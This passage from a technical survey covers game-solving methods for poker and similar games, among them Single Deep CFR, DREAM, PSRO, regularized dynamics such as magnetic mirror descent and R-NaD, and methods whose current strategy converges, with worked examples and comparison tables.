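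For a larger test, the four regret-based programs trained on 100 million games of flop hold'em and then played 20,000 hands against five rule-based players with different styles. The big blind was 100 chips.

| Algorithm | Average winnings (chips per hand) |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR with one sampled action per decision | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
| VR-DeepDCFR+ | 11.6 ± 1.2 |
| VR-DeepPDCFR+ | 11.3 ± 0.9 |

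Prediction made no measurable difference here. The margin over the older methods is large, at more than 130 mbb per hand against DREAM, but these winnings can't be compared with the original Deep CFR's exploitability of 37 mbb/g. The original Deep CFR also had the advantage of trying every action at the learning player's decisions.

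## Single Deep CFR (2019)

Steinberger's Single Deep CFR omits Deep CFR's average-policy network, because training does not depend on it. It trains the value networks as Deep CFR does and saves a copy of each one. At the start of each game, the program picks a saved network at random, choosing the one from iteration $t$ with probability proportional to $t$, and plays that network's strategy until the game ends. The name refers to the one remaining neural approximation, which is of the regrets.

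### Why one draw per game is enough

Suppose the player draws a network and play arrives at information set $I$. The probability that the network from iteration $t$ is in use there is

$$\frac{t\,\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}{\sum_{t'}t'\,\pi_i^{\sigma^{t'}}(I)},$$

which is the weight of iteration $t$ in Linear CFR's average strategy. The program never calculates it. A network whose strategy seldom leads to $I$ is seldom in use there, as with the past strategies that Fictitious Self-Play samples.

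In the earlier example, a player's strategy at some information set is (1, 0) in iteration 1, with own reach 0.2, and (0, 1) in iteration 2, with own reach 0.6. In 1,500 games, the player draws network 1 about 500 times and reaches the information set in about 100 of those games. It draws network 2 about 1,000 times and reaches the set in about 600. The player therefore takes the first action in about 100 of 700 visits, or 1/7, the value that Deep CFR's average-policy network has to learn.

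The player has to keep the same network for the whole game, because drawing again at every decision would lose the reach weights and give the first action a probability of 1/3. The player also has to draw again for each new game, because an opponent who met the same network repeatedly could work out which one it was. Within one game, the opponent learns no more from observing play than they would against the explicitly computed average, since both methods give every sequence of actions the same probability.

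The linear weights favour later networks but spread play across many of them. After 180 iterations, the last network plays about 1.1% of games and the last 53 together play half. Each decision takes one network evaluation, however many networks are stored.

### Probabilities at one information set

Drawing a stored network is enough to choose actions, but some uses of a strategy need its probabilities. To compute them at $I$, the program evaluates every stored network at $I$ and at each of the player's earlier decisions leading to it. For each network, it multiplies the probabilities that the network's strategy gives to the actions the player took. The product is that strategy's own reach, which the program uses to form the weighted average.

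Suppose the player has bet once and now faces a raise, and there are three stored networks.

| Network | Probability of the earlier bet | Weight (iteration × own reach) | Probability of calling now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The average strategy calls with probability (0.18 + 0.40 + 0.24)/2.2, or about 0.37. Weighting by iteration alone would give 0.57, because network 3 would get its full weight even though it rarely makes the bet.

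The computation takes at most one evaluation per network for each of the player's decisions on the path. According to Steinberger, this takes a few seconds in poker on an ordinary processor. The program can drop a network as soon as its strategy gives probability 0 to an action the player took. If the program follows the game from the start and keeps a running product for each network, each new decision takes one evaluation per network.

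### What the two theorems establish

Steinberger's first theorem concerns Deep CFR's strategy memory. Even with perfect value networks, the memory is not guaranteed to represent the average strategy, for three reasons:

- A finite number of passes can miss an information set. With 10,000 passes per iteration and a reach probability of 1/10,000, this happens in about 37% of iterations, and the memory then has no record of that iteration's strategy there.
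- A finite memory holds whole numbers of records, so their frequencies cannot match an irrational ratio between two reach probabilities.
- If the strategies reach more information sets than the memory has places, some sets have no record at all.

The theorem shows that exactness isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't bound the error. Irrational ratios hardly matter with 40 million records, but the buffer has too few places for all the information sets in flop hold'em, which is a real limit.

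Under the second theorem, Single Deep CFR represents Linear CFR's average strategy without error, whether the program draws a network or computes the probabilities, if every value network predicts the advantages perfectly. The proof needs perfect predictions only to show that the networks' strategies match Linear CFR's. With imperfect networks, the program still plays the exact average of the strategies those networks produced. A bound on the regret of those strategies therefore carries over to the strategy it plays, with no extra term for imitation error.

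Steinberger concludes that Single Deep CFR approximates Linear CFR at least as well as Deep CFR does, provided it keeps every network. He adds that this does not guarantee stronger play, because the average strategy after a finite run is not yet an equilibrium, and an error in imitating it could happen to bring play closer to one.

### Leduc and five-flop hold'em

Both methods train their value networks in the same way, so Steinberger trained one set and used it for both. Differences between training runs therefore could not affect the comparison.

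Steinberger chose settings for Leduc poker that favoured Deep CFR. Each player's strategy memory held a million records, about 2,000 for each of the player's 468 information sets, and the networks had more parameters than the game has states. Single Deep CFR still reached lower exploitability, averaged over five runs, so training a network to imitate the average strategy increased exploitability even in a tiny game.

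The larger test was five-flop hold'em, which is flop hold'em with five public cards instead of three. Each iteration made 300,000 partial passes. Every 30 iterations, Steinberger trained average-policy networks on the records so far and played a match of 3 million hands between the two methods, with a margin of error of about 5 to 7 mbb/g. The strategy memories filled up by iteration 120 in every run. Single Deep CFR still won clearly after that, but it had also won by a sizable margin while the memories held every record, so lost records can't be the whole explanation.

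The matches also give a lower bound on Deep CFR's exploitability, since a best-responding opponent would win at least as much as Single Deep CFR did. They do not limit how exploitable Single Deep CFR could be.

### How far the average-policy network was off

Steinberger measured the imitation error directly after 180 iterations in five-flop hold'em. He simulated 200,000 games for each player, in which that player followed Single Deep CFR's average strategy and the opponent acted at random. At each of that player's decisions, he summed the absolute differences between the action probabilities from Single Deep CFR and Deep CFR.

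| Decisions already made in the game | Betting round | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | 0.012 | 0.017 | 200,000 |
| 1 | first | 0.013 | 0.018 | 100,000 |
| 2 | second | 0.052 | 0.048 | 80,000 |
| 3 | second | 0.083 | 0.075 | 83,000 |
| 4 | second | 0.113 | 0.109 | 37,000 |
| 5 | second | 0.175 | 0.206 | 5,000 |

Half of each difference is the probability that the average-policy network puts on the wrong actions, which is 0.6% at the first decision and almost 9% at the sixth. The standard deviation at the sixth decision is larger than the mean, so in some situations the two strategies differ far more than that. This pattern is to be expected, because later decisions are spread over many more information sets, each with fewer training records.

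When the differences are weighted by how often each decision came up, the fourth decision accounts for about 35% of the total and the sixth for about 4%, so the largest errors do not contribute the most. A real opponent would reach these decisions with different frequencies than a random one, and the pots are bigger late in the hand, so the chip losses could be distributed differently.

### A larger Leduc game and a sample of networks

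One of Steinberger's less favourable findings for Single Deep CFR is that its exploitability was close to Deep CFR's in the early iterations on a Leduc variant with 12 ranks and up to six bets per round. He suggests that a small deviation reveals less about a player's card with 12 ranks than with standard Leduc's three, and that the game is still small enough for training to visit every state often. He did not test this explanation, but the result suggests that an imitation error can be nearly harmless.

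When Steinberger stored only a reservoir sample of limited size from the networks trained in Leduc poker, exploitability levelled off and oscillated, at least for samples of up to 1,000 networks.

Matching pennies shows why a cap can have this effect. Suppose a long run of self-play has produced equal numbers of Heads and Tails strategies for each player, and the program keeps $m$ of them at random. The sample's share of Heads differs from 1/2 by chance, and the summed exploitability of the two sampled averages is about $1.6/\sqrt m$. For $m=1{,}000$ that is 0.05, whereas the exploitability of fictitious play's full average is near 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. More training doesn't reduce the sampling error, and each replacement in the reservoir changes it.

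Brown and colleagues were more optimistic, citing a 2016 paper by Eric Jackson for the view that keeping only some of the networks may be enough for strong play and low exploitability. Pluribus also averaged sparse snapshots, though nobody measured how much this weakened its play. Steinberger's result is more direct evidence on random samples of value networks, but it comes from one small game.

A program could instead drop the earliest networks on purpose. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz et al., 2026) searched for new forms of CFR using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. The resulting algorithm leaves the first 500 of 1,000 iterations out of the average. On games not used in the search, averaging from the first iteration instead typically made exploitability about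 a hundred times higher. A program that stores networks could similarly delete the first half, which it would use in only a quarter of games under linear weighting. However, the experiments used exact tabular CFR, and dropping early neural networks may not work as well.

### When storage stops being cheap

In five-flop hold'em, the value networks took very little storage. Each has fewer than 100,000 parameters and takes under 400 kilobytes. Together they took 120 megabytes of disk space, compared with about 25 gigabytes of working memory for each player's strategy memory during training. That much memory would hold more than 60,000 networks, while Deep CFR usually runs for a few hundred iterations. The program never needs to load all the networks at once.

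The saving in computation is smaller because training an average-policy network adds modestly to a run that trains well over a hundred value networks. Each average-policy network trained on about 410 million drawn records, ten times as many as one value network.

Storing the networks can take more space than a strategy memory when the networks are large or the iterations are many. A network with 100 million parameters takes about 400 megabytes, so saving one per iteration would exceed a 25-gigabyte strategy memory after about 60 iterations and reach 120 gigabytes after 300. Neural Fictitious Self-Play adjusts its networks after every 128 steps of play, so it has no small set of finished strategies to save. Copying its action-value network after each adjustment would produce about 78,000 copies per 10 million steps. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend storing value networks when both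 the iterations and the parameters are few.

Search during play is a harder case, because it needs explicit probabilities for many hands at once. To judge a position, a search program estimates how likely each player is to hold each possible hand, given the actions so far. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), which introduced ReBeL, describes a variant that values positions at the edge of its search according to the average strategy. ReBeL can keep that average in a table, since a search covers only part of the game. If the average had to come from 300 stored networks, a hold'em program would need nearly 400,000 evaluations per decision to get probabilities for all 1,326 two-card hands, even with running products, compared with 1,326 for a single average-policy network.

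Removing rare bad actions from the final strategy also requires explicit probabilities. Heinrich and Silver removed them by always taking the most probable action. A program that draws one network per game can alter each past strategy, but it cannot identify which actions are rare in the average strategy.

### DREAM

Like Deep CFR, Single Deep CFR needs a simulator that can return to a decision and try every action. *DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) removed this requirement by playing complete games with one action per decision. It reduces the resulting noise with the kind of extra value network that VR-DeepDCFR+ later used. Single Deep CFR did poorly when Steinberger and colleagues limited it to one action per decision without such a network.

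DREAM represents the average strategy as Single Deep CFR does. It saves the value network from each iteration, or from a random subset, and draws one per game with probability proportional to its iteration number $t$. Saving only a subset carries the risk that Steinberger found in Leduc poker.

Stored networks have another advantage in DREAM, where the learning player sometimes explores at random. This exploration would bias a strategy memory, as it does in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. Steinberger and colleagues note that an average-policy network can still be fitted if each record's weight is divided by the learning player's own probability of reaching that point. If that player chose each of four earlier actions with probability 0.3, the record's weight would be multiplied by about 123, and such large weights make training noisy. Drawing a stored network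 needs no correction, because playing the final games produces the weights.

DREAM's regret bound similarly applies to the strategies that its networks define, which are the ones it stores. Regret in the training games may be arbitrarily high because of exploration.

In Leduc, DREAM matched Single Deep CFR without using a simulator and needed about a hundred times fewer samples than Neural Fictitious Self-Play. In flop hold'em, it reached far lower exploitability after several days of training. The comparison somewhat favours DREAM, because the team tuned DREAM's settings but took most of Neural Fictitious Self-Play's from Heinrich and Silver, who had chosen them for Leduc and limit hold'em.

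The team approximated exploitability in flop hold'em by training a reinforcement learner against the frozen strategy and then playing a million hands. Each measurement took 12 hours on six processors. The method needs only sampled actions, so it works well with stored networks, but it gives a lower bound on exploitability because the learner may not find the best response.

### Populations with computed weights

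*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* introduced Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which calculates the weights of its stored policies, whereas Single Deep CFR fixes them in advance. PSRO keeps a population of policies for each player and uses simulated games to estimate the payoff of each policy against each of the opponent's. It computes a mixture over each player's policies from the resulting payoff table, trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against the opponent's mixture, and adds it to the population. During training and in final play, a player draws one policy from the mixture for each game, which gives each policy the correct reach weight for the same reason as in Single Deep CFR.

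PSRO is fictitious play when it weights all past policies equally, which is why *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* classifies Neural Fictitious Self-Play as a special case of PSRO. It is iterated best response when all the weight is on the newest policy, and an older method called double oracle when the weights are the equilibrium of the payoff table. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting from Rock adds Paper, puts all its weight on Paper, and adds Scissors. The table then contains the whole game, and its equilibrium gives each option a probability of one third. Fictitious play would approach the same mixture only gradually.

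Computing the weights requires a payoff table, which has $K^n$ entries when each of $n$ players has $K$ policies, and the program must estimate these entries by simulation. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) points out that the stored population also keeps growing during training, unlike the networks in Neural Fictitious Self-Play.

The 2017 experiments used a parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of policies in a laser-tag game on a grid. They measured how much reward policies lost when they played against policies from a different training run. The mixture lost much less than the top policy alone on two of three maps (5.5% versus 14.7%, and 8.2% versus 27%), but slightly more on the third (15% versus 11.8%).

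In Leduc poker, PSRO reduced exploitability faster than Neural Fictitious Self-Play at first, then levelled off, and Neural Fictitious Self-Play ended lower. The 2017 PSRO paper suggests that Neural Fictitious Self-Play learns a more accurate mixture deep in the tree, while PSRO mixes "at the top over full policies". PSRO's small population of best responses is a likelier cause than mixing at the top, which Single Deep CFR also does and which, by Kuhn's theorem, loses nothing in itself. Best responses hardly randomise, and after several decisions only a few of them may still be consistent with the actions so far, which leaves little to mix. Single Deep CFR has hundreds of strategies, many of which already randomise.

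Populations may also need to be very large because, as *XDO* (2021) notes, the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. In its example, player 2 makes one decision in each of two rock-paper-scissors games, so it has nine plans. PSRO had to add all nine in 122 of 150 trials. *XDO* avoids this by mixing separately at each information set, and the number of iterations it needs grows only linearly with the number of sets.

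Averaging also matters when calculating the weights. In the 2026 AlphaEvolve experiments, Li and colleagues solved PSRO's payoff table with a form of regret matching. Averaging its successive mixtures gave better results than using the last one, both for training new policies and for final play.

The best-known program of this kind is AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind (2019) trained a league of agents against one another and used a Nash mixture of them to play professionals. Such a mixture is an equilibrium only among the league's members, so an opponent could still exploit it with a strategy the league never found.

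## Regularized self-play, whose current strategy converges

If a program's latest strategy is safe to play, the program needs neither a network that imitates the average strategy nor a store of old strategies. In ordinary self-play the latest strategy keeps cycling, so making it safe requires a different learning rule. Researchers call the goal of making the latest strategy converge last-iterate convergence.

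### The case against averaging

Lee and colleagues object that averaging takes memory and computation and does not work well with neural networks. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally give the average of their strategies, which is why Deep CFR needed a separate network to learn the average. Ren, Wu and colleagues add in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) that this separate network introduces its own errors, and that the average includes the poor strategies from the start of a run.

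Those early strategies also limit how fast the average converges. Suppose a run reaches the exact equilibrium in round 100 and stays there. After 10,000 rounds, about 1% of a uniform average still comes from the early play, so the error typically shrinks no faster than $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Lee and colleagues contrast this with linear convergence, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor every round.

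Some of these problems can be fixed. Weighting round $t$ by $t$ cuts the 1% to 0.01%, and Single Deep CFR plays the average without any imitation error. The extra memory is harder to avoid. The team that solved limit hold'em used that memory to store an average strategy, which it then discarded.

### A penalty for leaving a reference strategy

The main remedy is to change the payoffs. Each player has a reference strategy and pays a penalty for straying from it, for example $\mu/2$ times the squared distance. Write $z$ for the two players' strategies side by side and $r$ for their references. In a matrix game, the direction in which each player would like to move is

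$$g(z)=G(z)-\mu\,(z-r),$$

where $G$ comes from the original payoffs. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, $G(z-z')\cdot(z-z')=0$ for any two strategy pairs. The original payoffs push at a right angle to the line between them, which is why play circles. The penalty adds a pull inwards.

The same identity shows that the altered game has only one equilibrium. If $z$ and $z'$ were both equilibria, neither player could gain by moving from one towards the other, so $g(z)\cdot(z'-z)\le0$ and $g(z')\cdot(z-z')\le0$. Adding these inequalities and cancelling terms gives $\mu\lVert z-z'\rVert^2\le0$, so $z=z'$.

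In matching pennies the whole process has a formula. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the players lean towards Heads, from −1 to 1, so that player 1 earns $xy$. With references $a$ and $b$, the players move according to

$$\dot x=y-\mu(x-a),\qquad \dot y=-x-\mu(y-b).$$

Play spirals into the altered equilibrium, and its distance from that point shrinks as $e^{-\mu s}$ over time $s$. The altered equilibrium is $\mu/\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$ times as far from the true equilibrium as the reference is, or about a fifth as far when $\mu=0.2$.

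A program can approach the true equilibrium in two ways. It can shrink the penalty, but play then converges more slowly. Ending at 0.0003 of the starting distance in a single stage would require $\mu=0.0003$, and play would need about 15,000 units of time to come within 1% of its target. The program can instead keep $\mu=0.2$ and, each time play settles, move the reference to that point. Five such stages, each about 23 units long, reach the same distance.

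Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, give the general version: the bias is proportional to $\mu$ times the reference's distance from equilibrium. (The objective they print has the penalty's signs reversed, which would reward straying, but their update rule has them right.)

### Magnetic mirror descent

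Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent in 2023. It measures distance from the reference by relative entropy, which compares probabilities by their ratios. They call the reference a magnet. At an information set with current strategy $\sigma_t$, action values $q$ and reference $\rho$, the update that Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, gives in logarithms amounts to

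$$\sigma_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\bigl[\sigma_t(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}\bigr]^{c}\,\rho(a)^{1-c},\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+\eta\lambda}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The term in square brackets is a multiplicative-weights step, and the rest of the formula blends the result with the reference.

For example, in matching pennies with a uniform reference and $\eta=\lambda=0.5$, both players might start by playing Heads with probability 0.8. Player 1 then earns an average of 0.6 from Heads and $-0.6$ from Tails. Multiplicative weights raises player 1's odds of Heads from 4 to $4e^{0.6}=7.29$. Because the reference is uniform, the regularized odds are these odds to the power $c=0.8$, which is $7.29^{0.8}=4.90$, so player 1 plays Heads with probability 0.83. The same calculation lowers player 2's probability of Heads from 0.8 to 0.65. $H$, the earlier measure of distance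 from equilibrium, falls from 0.45 to 0.34, whereas multiplicative weights alone would have raised it to 0.50.

Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance by $c\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which is 0.89 here. A weaker penalty needs smaller steps. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.1 and the step size stays at 0.5, the factor is 1.06 and play spirals outwards again. A step size of 0.1 brings the factor back below 1, but the distance then shrinks by only half a percent per round.

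Leal's experiments fit this calculation. Magnetic mirror descent with a small fixed penalty failed to converge on four of six small games, and in Kuhn poker exploitability rose sharply once the penalty's strength dropped below about 0.2. Larger payoffs act like larger steps. On 180 random matrix games, a version with a moving reference failed to converge on about half with the same step size for every game, but converged on all of them when Leal divided the step size by each game's payoff range.

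While the reference stays fixed, the current strategy converges only to the altered equilibrium. Setting $\sigma_{t+1}=\sigma_t$ in the update gives $\sigma(a)\propto\rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}$. With a uniform reference, this is a quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to model players who are less likely to make a mistake the more it lowers their payoff. In matching pennies it is the same as the true equilibrium, because both are uniform.

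The regularized equilibrium differs from the game's own equilibrium in the earlier variant, where player 1 wins 3 points when both choose Heads and both should choose Heads a third of the time. With $\lambda=1$, players 1 and 2 settle on Heads with probabilities 0.47 and 0.31, and their summed exploitability is 0.31. With $\lambda=0.1$, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.32, and the summed exploitability is 0.05. Moving the reference to the strategies reached with $\lambda=0.1$ and repeating the process with the same $\lambda$ reduces the summed exploitability to 0.005.

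Sokota and colleagues proved linear convergence to the altered equilibrium in game trees with exact payoffs. According to *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026), Sokota and colleagues also tried a magnet that continuously trails the current strategy, and it converged faster than shrinking the penalty. They tested this only in games small enough for tables.

### Regularized Nash Dynamics and Stratego

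Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), developed by Julien Pérolat and colleagues at DeepMind, alters the rewards and moves the reference in jumps. When a player takes action $a$, the method subtracts $\lambda\ln(\sigma(a)/\rho(a))$ from the player's reward. This penalizes choosing the action more often than the reference does and rewards choosing it less often. The players learn in the altered game until play settles, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference, and the cycle repeats.

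Their 2021 analysis covers game trees with exact payoffs in continuous time. According to Li and Huang, it shows linear convergence to the equilibrium of each altered game and eventual convergence to the original equilibrium, but gives no rate for the latter.

In 2022 the team used this method to build DeepNash, which plays Stratego, a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces and cannot see the ranks of the opponent's. DeepNash plays with its latest network and does not search ahead. Maidment and colleagues note that it adds to the basic loop by interpolating gradually from one reference to the next and by using a moving average of the network's parameters to approximate the point where play settles. The best-known system of this kind therefore already used an average. The convergence proof does not cover DeepNash, because it learns from sampled games with a neural network.

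A later Stratego program, which Sokota, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues described in 2025, reached superhuman play with a simpler reference, the uniform strategy. Its penalty for departing from that strategy shrinks as $(1+\rho C)^{-q}$, where $\rho$ is now the fraction of training completed. With $C=100$ and $q=1$, for example, the penalty's strength halves in the first 1% of training and then falls slowly to about 1% of its starting value. Maidment and colleagues say that such a schedule keeps the strategy from becoming nearly deterministic too early. The program also searches during play, so its results can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

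Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, point out that moving the reference requires the user to choose both how strong the penalty is and how often the reference moves, and that settings that suit one set of payoffs may not suit another. In their rock-paper-scissors game with continuously changing payoffs, penalised learning oscillated widely.

### Convergence without a penalty

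Optimistic methods leave the payoffs alone and count the latest payoff twice, as a guess at the next one. In the logarithmic coordinates used earlier for matching pennies, player 1's update changes from $a\leftarrow a+\eta\tanh b_t$ to

$$a\leftarrow a+\eta\,(2\tanh b_t-\tanh b_{t-1}).$$

Near the equilibrium, the ordinary rule with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about $1+\eta^2/2$ per round, and the optimistic rule multiplies it by about $1-\eta^2/2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by about half a percent per round under the ordinary rule and shrinks by about half a percent under the optimistic rule.

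Lee and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for several optimistic methods on game trees with exact payoffs. Some of these methods use a dilated regularizer, which measures how far a strategy moves at each information set and weights this by the player's own reach probability. This splits the update into a small calculation at each information set. One version, based on entropy, converges linearly if the equilibrium is unique.

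The guarantees are weaker in practice than they look. The theory requires very small steps, and Ren, Wu and colleagues note that larger steps can make play worse even in Leduc poker. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the current strategy of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly on some matrix games, although its average strategy has an error of order $1/T$ after $T$ iterations on every matrix game. Noisy payoffs also cause difficulty because they make the latest payoff a poor guess at the next.

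Zhang and Stella instead use a rule from evolutionary game theory, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Each action gains probability in proportion to how much better it currently does than the player's strategy, and actions that do worse gain nothing. The rule resembles regret matching but keeps no running totals of regret. In matrix games with noisy payoffs, they prove that the strategies converge to within a distance of equilibrium that depends on the noise. They extend the method to game trees using counterfactual values. With exact payoffs, it reaches equilibrium without having to move a reference strategy.

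### Regret matching whose current strategy converges

The fastest programs for poker use regret matching, so several groups have tried to make its current strategy converge. Reward-transformed CFR+ (RTCFR+) applies the penalty method. An early version lacked a convergence proof for game trees, and Ren, Wu and colleagues found that its performance depended heavily on the penalty's strength and the choice of reference. Poor settings made it converge slowly, oscillate or stall. They proposed rules that adjust both during the run and proved eventual convergence on game trees.

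*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the current strategy of CFR+ converges when the game has both a penalty and a minimum probability for every action. The minimum gives every information set a positive probability of being reached, though that probability can be very small. With a minimum of 0.001, a player's own choices lead to a point three decisions deep with probability at least $10^{-9}$. RTCFR+ uses CFR+ to solve a sequence of these altered games. Tuning a step size for each game would be impractical, but CFR+ doesn't have one. The method makes full passes through the game tree, so its payoffs are exact.

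In their experiments, RTCFR+ converged much faster than earlier methods with a last-iterate guarantee and did no worse than versions of CFR that average. They describe it as the first last-iterate method to do so. Matching the average is only a modest gain in accuracy, but the program no longer needs the second table, although it must store a reference strategy.

Scale-invariant regret matching needs no reference. In ordinary regret matching, a round's payoffs change the action probabilities less when the regret totals are larger, so the length of the vector of totals acts as an inverse step size. The scale-invariant version controls that length before each round. The player adds a prediction of the coming payoffs to the totals, then subtracts the same amount from every entry so that the positive part of the vector keeps its old length. For example, if the totals are 3 for Heads and 1 for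 Tails, and the player expects Tails to earn one point more, the sums are 3 and 2. Subtracting 0.32 from each restores the length of $\sqrt{10}$, and the player chooses Heads with probability 0.61. After the round, the player corrects the totals by the error in the prediction.

Li and Huang proved that the length grows to a finite limit, so the effective step size settles. The current strategies then converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. If the equilibrium is unique, convergence near it is linear, provided the limiting step size is small enough. They could measure the limit in 184 of their 216 random games, and all 184 met this condition. Earlier work shows that no method that retains all its past regrets can guarantee one rate for every game, so the speed necessarily depends on the game.

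This version evaluates the payoffs twice per round. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) obtains similar results with one evaluation, both when the players update at the same time and when they take turns. Two other 2026 papers, by Sullins and Kash and by Nguyen and colleagues, prove that the one-evaluation method converges but do not give a rate.

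These proofs all cover matrix games with exact payoffs, and for poker there are only experiments. The growth of the regret vector tracked the distance to equilibrium closely enough that Li and Huang could run the computationally demanding best-response check 126 times less often in Kuhn poker and 64 times less often in Leduc poker.

### Playing the average in every round

Cai and colleagues found a general way to turn a method whose average converges into one whose current strategy does. Each player runs the original learning method privately and, in round $t$, plays the average of all its private strategies so far. The private learner needs to know what its strategy would have earned against the opponent's private strategy, which nobody played. The player can work this out. If $\bar u^t$ is the list of action payoffs observed in round $t$, then

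$$u^t=t\,\bar u^t-\sum_{k<t}u^k .$$

Suppose player 2's private probabilities of Heads in matching pennies are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Player 2 plays the averages 1, 0.75 and 0.567, so Heads earns player 1 payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0.133. The formula returns 1, then $2\times0.5-1=0$, then $3\times0.133-1=-0.6$, which are the payoffs Heads would earn against the private strategies. The private learners therefore behave exactly as in ordinary self-play, including the cycles, while the players use the averages of the private strategies.

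The method requires each payoff to be linear in the player's own strategy and in the opponents' joint strategy. This condition holds in two-player matrix games and in polymatrix games, where each player plays a separate two-player game against each neighbour. The condition fails in the earlier example of guessing whether two opponents will choose the same side of a coin. Two-player game trees satisfy the condition if the program averages with reach weights, so the recovery step should work there too. However, Cai and colleagues prove their rates only for matrix and polymatrix games.

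Every player must also follow the procedure, or the recovered payoffs will be wrong. As a safeguard, a player can track its own regret and switch to a standard method if the regret grows faster than it should.

With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private method and exact payoffs, the error after $T$ rounds is of order $(\log d)/T$, where $d$ is the number of actions. This guarantee holds in every round. If it only had to hold in the final round, the problem would be trivial, because a program could run any regret-minimizing method for $T-1$ rounds and play the average in round $T$.

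Noise does more harm because the formula multiplies errors by $t$. At round 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the observed payoffs becomes an error of 1 in the recovered payoffs. When a player sees only the payoff of the action it took, Cai and colleagues repeat the strategy of stage $t$ for about $t^4$ rounds and average the results. The first $t$ stages then take about $t^5$ rounds, so an error of $1/t$ after $t$ stages is an error of about $T^{-1/5}$ after $T$ rounds.

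Players can do better if they see each other's actions. The algorithm in Zhang's *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) also plays an average of hidden strategies, but gives less weight to rounds where the hidden and visible strategies differ widely. With $d$ actions, its error after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.1 with ten actions takes 1,000 rounds instead of a million.

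| Method | Games the proof covers | Payoffs | Guarantee for the current strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized Nash Dynamics | game trees, continuous time | exact | reaches equilibrium, no rate |
| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed reference | game trees | exact | linear, to the altered equilibrium |
| Optimistic mirror descent | game trees | exact | reaches equilibrium, some versions linearly |
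| Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics | matrix games, extended to trees | noisy | settles within a distance set by the noise |
| RTCFR+ | game trees | exact | converges in each altered game |
| Scale-invariant regret matching | matrix games | exact | reaches equilibrium, linearly under conditions |
| Averages in play, optimistic weights | matrix and polymatrix games | exact or noisy | $\log d/T$ or $T^{-1/5}$ |
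| Averages in play, visible actions | matrix games | noisy | $\sqrt{d/T}$ |

Playing the average strategy does not resolve the objections to averaging, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, because each player still has to compute the average. With neural networks, the problem would be worse than in Deep CFR, because the program would need a network for the average throughout training, and the factor $t$ would magnify that network's errors before they reached the learner.

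### The running average as the reference

Two papers from June 2026 bring the average back in a gentler role, as the reference that the current strategy must not leave. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, takes an optimistic step to an intermediate strategy $\hat x_{t+1}$ and then mixes in a little of the player's own average:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,\hat x_{t+1}+\beta\,\bar x_t .$$

The default $\beta$ is 0.02 and stays constant. The pull toward the average disappears when the current strategy matches it, so it does not bias the final result as a fixed reference does, and the penalty does not need to be reduced over time. Savcı proves convergence for matrix games with exact payoffs when play starts close to an equilibrium that uses every action. Convergence from other starting points is a conjecture, and it fails when $\beta$ is large. The strategy and its average can then agree too early and stall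 with an exploitability of about 0.1.

After 5,000 rounds of matching pennies, GARIP's current strategy had an exploitability of 0.0001. The average strategy of fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.02, which agrees with the $\sqrt{2/t}$ calculated by hand. On random games with ten actions per player, GARIP reached 0.003 and fictitious play reached 0.028.

The average did better in Kuhn poker. With a neural network, GARIP reached a summed exploitability of 0.076, compared with 0.30 for R-NaD and 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent, but fictitious play with exact best responses reached 0.043. All three regularized methods ran at default settings, so GARIP's lead over the other two is less than it seems. Savcı expects tuning R-NaD to close much of the gap, as it did on matrix games.

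GARIP's clearer advantage is that it is harder to set up badly. A reference that lags too far behind pulls the strategy back to an outdated one. If R-NaD's reference moves every 200 updates, it is up to 200 updates old, and 100 on average. A moving average that moves 1% of the way to the latest parameters at each update always lags by about 100 updates. In a simple grid game with neural networks, R-NaD with this setting collapsed into an exploitable strategy in 10 of 40 runs, and the moving average in none. R-NaD also avoided collapse when its reference moved every 100 updates, which gives the same maximum lag. Over all the settings that Savcı tried, the two methods collapsed about equally often.

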